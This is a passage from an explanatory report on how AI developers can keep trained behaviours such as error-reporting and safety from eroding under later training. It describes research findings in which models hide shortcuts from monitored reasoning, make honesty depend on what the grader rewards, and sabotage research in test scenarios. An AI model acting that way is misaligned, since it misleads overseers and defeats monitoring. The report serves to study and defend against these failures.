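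| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the solutions fairly measure how often the model took shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse.

The figures come from one small training run that wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although two runs can't show how large the effect would usually be.

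Such accidents have happened at more than one company. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. That figure doesn't show how much the exposure changed the model, but developers who plan to rely on written reasoning after reducing other checks need to verify that their training program hasn't been scoring it.

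## Keeping the behaviour through later training

A behaviour can persist after developers withdraw its support, yet disappear when they later train the model for other purposes. Education researchers have studied a similar loss by testing children again months or years after a programme ends.

### How long the effects of educational programmes last

*How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) combined 87 randomised trials of programmes that taught children and teenagers reading, maths, social skills or how to avoid drugs. At the end of the programmes, participants scored on average 0.30 standard deviations above the comparison group. This advantage fell to 0.21 six to twelve months later and to 0.07 after one to two years.

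Those averages cover different trials at different times, so Watts and colleagues also predicted each later effect from the initial effect on the same measure:

effect after 6 to 12 months = 0.06 + 0.46 × initial effect

An initial effect of 0.30 becomes about 0.20, and an effect of 0.60 becomes about 0.34. The 0.06 is the average later effect of a programme that had no measured effect when it ended, and it may reflect benefits that the original test missed. The 0.06 also makes small effects look more durable, since an initial effect of 0.15 falls only to 0.13.

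*Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* (Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues, 2024) examined 223 effects from 54 programmes, mostly on reading and language. It found no sign that gains in "unconstrained" skills, such as vocabulary, lasted longer over six to twelve months than gains in "constrained" skills, such as phonics. In some versions of the analysis, gains in constrained skills lasted slightly longer. A popular theory predicts that gains in unconstrained skills should last longer because these skills keep growing throughout life, whereas nearly all children eventually master constrained skills, so teaching those early gives only a temporary lead.

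Watts and colleagues tried to predict how well effects would persist from twelve features of the programmes, including the children's age, the length of the programme and whether it involved parents. Programmes for older children kept more of their effect than programmes for the youngest, and narrowly focused programmes kept more than broad ones. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running twelve tests, and after one to two years the difference between age groups was reversed. Persistence varied a good deal between trials, but the features explained little of the variation. Of 199 initial effects larger than 0.20, only 37 had not shrunk a year later, and the researchers could see no pattern in which ones.

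A developer can't use the 46% figure as a forecast for a model. The trials measure the participants' lead over other children, which shrinks if the others catch up, even when the participants have forgotten nothing, whereas a model that scores lower than before on the same tasks has lost some of what it learned. The failed forecasts are more relevant to developers. Researchers had good theories about which programmes would have lasting effects, but the initial effect was still a better predictor than all twelve features.

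### Why new training can erase an old behaviour

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so an update that improves its maths also slightly changes how it answers a request for medical advice. The maths reward doesn't correct that side effect. Over thousands of updates, the model can lose abilities that nobody meant to remove, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. They used supervised fine-tuning for some versions and GRPO for others, then tested them all on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

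The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model:

shift = average over new tasks x of D(P_original(· | x) ‖ P_new(· | x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which context distillation also uses. Developers can calculate the shift using only prompts for the new task, without data on the abilities they want to protect.

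Suppose the new task is to label a picture of an even digit, and any even number counts as correct. The original model answers 4 in 60% of attempts, 8 in 20% and 7, which is wrong, in the other 20%. Two trained models are both right 98% of the time:

| Model | Answers 4 | Answers 8 | Answers 7 | Shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Trained by reward | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% | 0.30 |
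| Trained on examples that always say 8 | 1% | 97% | 2% | 2.60 |

Reinforcement learning reduces the wrong answers without changing the balance between 4 and 8, because the reward favours neither. Training on the examples makes the model replace its usual answer with one that is no better. The title of Shenfeld and colleagues' paper refers to reinforcement learning's tendency to find a solution close to the original model. They prove that it finds the closest solution under simplified conditions, including a reward of either 0 or 1.

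The main test used a similar task with a small image network that had also learned to recognise clothing. As the network learned the new labels, the shift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in its weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

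Another experiment makes it more likely that the shift itself matters. The researchers found the set of correct labels that would shift the image network least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but ordinary demonstrations are seldom chosen to stay close to what the model already does.

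### How fresh the training data has to be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two kinds of training on other models and tasks. The table shows, in percentage points, each model's gain on the task it trained on and its average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning, gain | Fine-tuning, loss | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss |
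|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The demonstrations came from a larger model, but this explained only part of the forgetting. Models also forgot a lot when they trained on correct answers they had written themselves before training began. When the researchers collected new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. A model's own answers seem to protect much less against forgetting once training has changed the model.

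Both teams credit on-policy training, but they disagree about why it helps. Chen and colleagues found that how far a model had shifted from the original didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how a shift on one task damages another, and neither team tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Developers can use a large shift as a warning, but a small one doesn't prove that the old behaviour is intact.

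### The erosion of safety training

In 2023, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data was harmless. Work from 2024 suggested that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, later training that changes how answers begin could undo much of the safety training's effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models resist further training and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

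Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether reinforcement learning does the same damage by giving models harmful requests before and after training on maths or code. The share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning, but rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

The average for reinforcement learning is too reassuring. The table gives the share of harmful answers on the largest test, which had 1,000 requests.

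| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | Reinforcement learning on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, assistant | Reinforcement learning on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths model | Reinforcement learning on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths model | Reinforcement learning on maths (another method) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
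| Qwen2.5 32B, assistant | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, assistant | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement came from a maths model that gave mostly harmful answers to begin with, so it had little safety training to lose. All three assistants gave harmful answers slightly more often, and the increase for the largest one is too big to be chance on this test. Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, although the models also trained on different data.

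Cho and colleagues' theory, in which reinforcement learning makes each approach to a problem more or less common according to how often it succeeds, helps explain when the damage should be small. Suppose a model takes a careful approach 80% of the time and a reckless one 20% of the time. If both succeed equally often, training should leave the balance unchanged. If the reward gives the reckless approach twice the weight, its share rises to 33%. Maths problems rarely reward recklessness, but a long computer task with a weak checker might.

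### When harmless training washes out good conduct

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied two published versions of Qwen3-32B. Both had learned from answers by Claude that expressed a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the model less self-interested. One had first gone through midtraining, an extra stage in which the model reads documents written for the purpose, here about that philosophy. The researchers measured misconduct in fictional scenarios that tempted the model to commit murder or smuggle out data.

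They then trained both versions on ordinary requests unrelated to the philosophy, with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself. The models' scores on hard science questions recovered, but their misconduct rose again. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the version with midtraining. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

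This result seems to conflict with the finding that training on a model's own answers protects it. The likely reason is that these answers reflected how Qwen3-32B behaved before it learned the philosophy. Training on them would pull the model back towards that earlier behaviour, which both restored its science scores and removed its new conduct.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from Anthropic. They trained small Claude models on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and also trained some of them on high-quality examples of good conduct. The models kept their advantage over an ordinary version throughout later reinforcement learning. But the tasks in that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was closer to more training in the same behaviour than to training in something unrelated.

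The same researchers found that a model was more likely to sabotage research in a test scenario when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that models return to what they learned in pretraining wherever safety training has left a gap. If they are right, a model that seems to have forgotten a behaviour may in some cases never have learned to apply it in that situation.

Reinforcement learning can also make good conduct depend on who is grading. OpenAI used invented documents to teach a model that its grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while the company's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. Late in reinforcement learning, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model could pass every retest it believes is graded and behave differently elsewhere.

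None of these experiments covers the case that matters most to a developer who wants to end oversight, in which a large model learns good conduct, stops receiving any reward for it, and then goes through a long period of reinforcement learning on other skills. De la Fuente and Conmy name later reinforcement learning on capabilities as an important next test.

### Mixing the old behaviour into new training

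Replay means mixing examples from earlier training into later training to limit the damage that later updates do to the old behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the reverse use, protecting the model's general abilities while it learned the new philosophy. When they mixed in ordinary requests from the start, with answers by Qwen3-32B, the model kept most of its science score and its good conduct. When they added the same kind of examples only afterwards, the science score recovered but the conduct eroded. Another model's answers to the same requests didn't protect the science score.

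*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to what a developer would do in practice. The researchers, at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on the normal mixture, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct and significantly worse on three. It did at least as well on maths, science and programming.

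The reward mattered more than the conversations. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement. Replay that only shows a model the old situations may therefore do little. One drawback was that refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice to see how much good conduct would remain. The table shows how far scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a version that hadn't been through reinforcement learning.

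| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with the 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The bad advice damaged the model's health answers almost as much, but its conduct elsewhere much less. The comparison doesn't show that the 5% was responsible, because this test didn't include a model trained on the normal mixture. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a long period of any reinforcement learning might make conduct harder to change.

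### Penalising drift

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from an earlier version of itself:

adjusted reward = reward − β × D(P_new ‖ P_original)

The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. In the digit example, both trained models earn an average reward of 0.98. With β at 0.1, the adjusted reward is about 0.96 for the model that kept its balance between 4 and 8 and about 0.84 for the one that switched to 8, so the penalty favours the model that changed less.

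On-policy training already tends to produce small changes, so the penalty may add little. Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO and got about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The penalty might help more when a reward favours a large change in behaviour, but it would also slow new learning most in those cases.

To keep a behaviour after removing its support, developers who penalise a model for moving away from a reference model should use a copy saved after the support was gone and the behaviour had passed its tests. A penalty based on a copy from before the model learned the behaviour would train the behaviour out again.

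### Spaced practice and bringing support back

Replay resembles spaced practice, in which people return to a skill at intervals. People need refreshers because memories fade with time, but a model needs them because other training changes its weights. Its refreshers should therefore depend on how much training it has had rather than on elapsed time. Testing also helps people remember, but it doesn't change a model's weights, so retests can reveal a loss without preventing it.

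Watts and colleagues didn't test refresher sessions, so their results don't show whether returning to the material would have slowed the fade-out.

If a retest shows a loss, developers can bring back some of the support. In AutoScaffold, hints returned late in training, although nobody tested whether they helped. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model can recover a forgotten ability with a little retraining, or sometimes with a well-chosen prompt alone. *ThinkSafe* (2026) warns that repairing safety can damage reasoning. Its method steers the model towards refusing harmful requests, then fine-tunes the model on the explanations it writes. Training on the model's own text should change the model less than training on another model's answers would.

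### A worked retest plan

Suppose a developer has removed a rule requiring a model to report its own errors, and the model still reports 90% of them on held-out tasks. The developer saves a copy of the model before the next stage, which is 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths and code with no reward for reporting errors.

At each retest, the saved copy and the current one attempt the same new tasks without the rule. If only the current copy does worse, harder tasks can't be the reason. The developer should compare the current copy with the original saved copy, not with the previous retest, because five drops of two points each would otherwise go unnoticed.

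The number of tasks determines how small a drop the retest can detect. The table shows the drop that a retest would detect 80% of the time, assuming a starting rate of 90% and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Tasks per retest | Drop it can detect |
|---:|---:|
| 40 | 22 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 200 | 9 points |
| 400 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

These figures are cautious because they ignore the benefit of giving both copies the same tasks. By the same calculation, detecting a drop of five points takes about 540 tasks, but a task-by-task comparison needs only about 270 if the current copy newly fails 8% of the tasks and newly passes 3%. The figures also apply only to the overall rate. If 200 tasks are split equally among four kinds of work, with 50 tasks each, the retest can reliably detect only a drop of about 20 points or more in any one kind.

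Detecting rare misconduct takes many more attempts. A model that does something harmful 1% of the time has a 95% chance of doing it at least once in 300 attempts. Detecting a doubling from 0.73% to 1.46%, like the one Tu and Tu saw when they shortened their model's prompt, would take about 2,500 attempts by each copy.

The developer here retests every 100 steps on 200 tasks and treats a drop of at least six points as an alarm. Ten retests would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time, so the developer follows each alarm with a second test on 400 new tasks and confirms it if the drop is at least four points. About 1% of ten-retest runs then produce a false confirmation, and the two tests together catch a real nine-point drop about 80% of the time. The results below are invented.

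| Retest | Tasks | Saved copy | Current copy | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Step 100 | 200 | 90% | 88% | Continue |
| Step 200 | 200 | 91% | 82% | Test again with new tasks |
| Step 200, second test | 400 | 90% | 83% | Bring support back |
| Step 300 | 200 | 90% | 87% | Keep the support |
| Step 400 | 400 | 90% | 89% | Remove the rule again, keep the practice |
| Step 500 | 200 | 91% | 90% | Continue |

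Before bringing support back at step 200, the developer also runs the current copy with the rule in its prompt. If the copy then reports 92% of its errors, it can still follow the rule but no longer does so unprompted. The developer then makes error-reporting tasks 5% of the training mixture, rewards honest reports, and puts the rule in a quarter of those prompts. The 5% share comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues and is only a starting point.

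If the rate stays near 83% even with the rule, the prompt alone won't repair the damage. The developer should then go back to the saved copy and repeat the 200 steps with the practice tasks included from the start.

Between retests, the developer can track how far the model's answers to the maths and code prompts have moved from those of the saved copy, and retest early if the difference suddenly jumps. Regular retests are still needed when the difference is steady, because the three assistants in Cho and colleagues' experiments became slightly more harmful under the kind of training that usually causes the least forgetting.
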